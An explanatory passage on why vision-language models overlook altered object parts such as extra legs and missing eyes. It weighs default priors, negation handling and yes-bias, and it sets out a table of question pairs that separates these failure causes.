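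The clearest example is Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters. Its counting function marks the position of each leg, and the number of marks is the answer. It was right for 74% of the animals with an extra leg, compared with 2% for the five leading models. The usual number of legs can still affect where it places the marks, but it has no step where it can recall the total instead of counting. This method doesn't work for every kind of image, since Moondream scored 2% on game boards and zero on patterned grids.

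Similar defaults occur with faces. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) tested models on pareidolia pictures. The models responded to the face-like patterns, but several answered "Human" where people saw an animal or a cartoon character. These models have some information about how faces are arranged, and then fill in the most familiar kind of face. They might also fill in a missing eye, although choosing the wrong category is a different error from overlooking a part.

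### Questions about absence

A model can also fail because of how the question is worded. "A face without glasses" and "a face with glasses" both mention glasses. If a model matches pictures to the nouns in a description and gives little weight to "without", it will choose a face with glasses in both cases, however well it recognizes glasses. This error would come from mishandling negation, so it wouldn't be evidence about the model's knowledge of faces.

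Yes-or-no questions have a related problem. Alzahrani and colleagues left them out because vision-language models tend to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows. Vo and colleagues had used them as a check, asking, for example, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Their five models were right 100% of the time on the original pictures and 25.11% of the time on the altered ones. But the correct answer was always "yes" for the originals and always "no" for the altered pictures, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and 0%. They also showed the models the two versions side by side and asked whether the animals had the same number of legs. The correct answer was again "no", and the models gave it only 12% of the time. These results fit a general preference for "yes" about as well as they fit the claim that models rely on what is usual.

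The engineer can separate these causes by asking two opposite questions about each of two photographs, one of a complete face and one of a face without a left eye. Each way of answering produces a different pattern across the four answers.

| How the model answers | Complete face: "Is the left eye visible?" | Complete face: "Is the left eye missing?" | No left eye: "Is the left eye visible?" | No left eye: "Is the left eye missing?" |
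|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the picture and the wording | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| From what is usual | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Always "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From the picture, treating "missing" as "visible" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes altered object parts and counts, and uses yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions about the same picture. If a model overlooks a part only in the yes-or-no version, the question format is probably the cause.

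The wording of the questions is unlikely to explain most of the overlooked parts, because the counting questions contain no negation and cannot be answered with "yes". Wording also does not easily explain why the errors are hard to correct. Guo and colleagues gave models more reasoning, tools for examining the picture and further training on an easier set of missing parts, but saw little improvement. In some cases, the model reported a part as present even though a tool's output indicated that it was absent.
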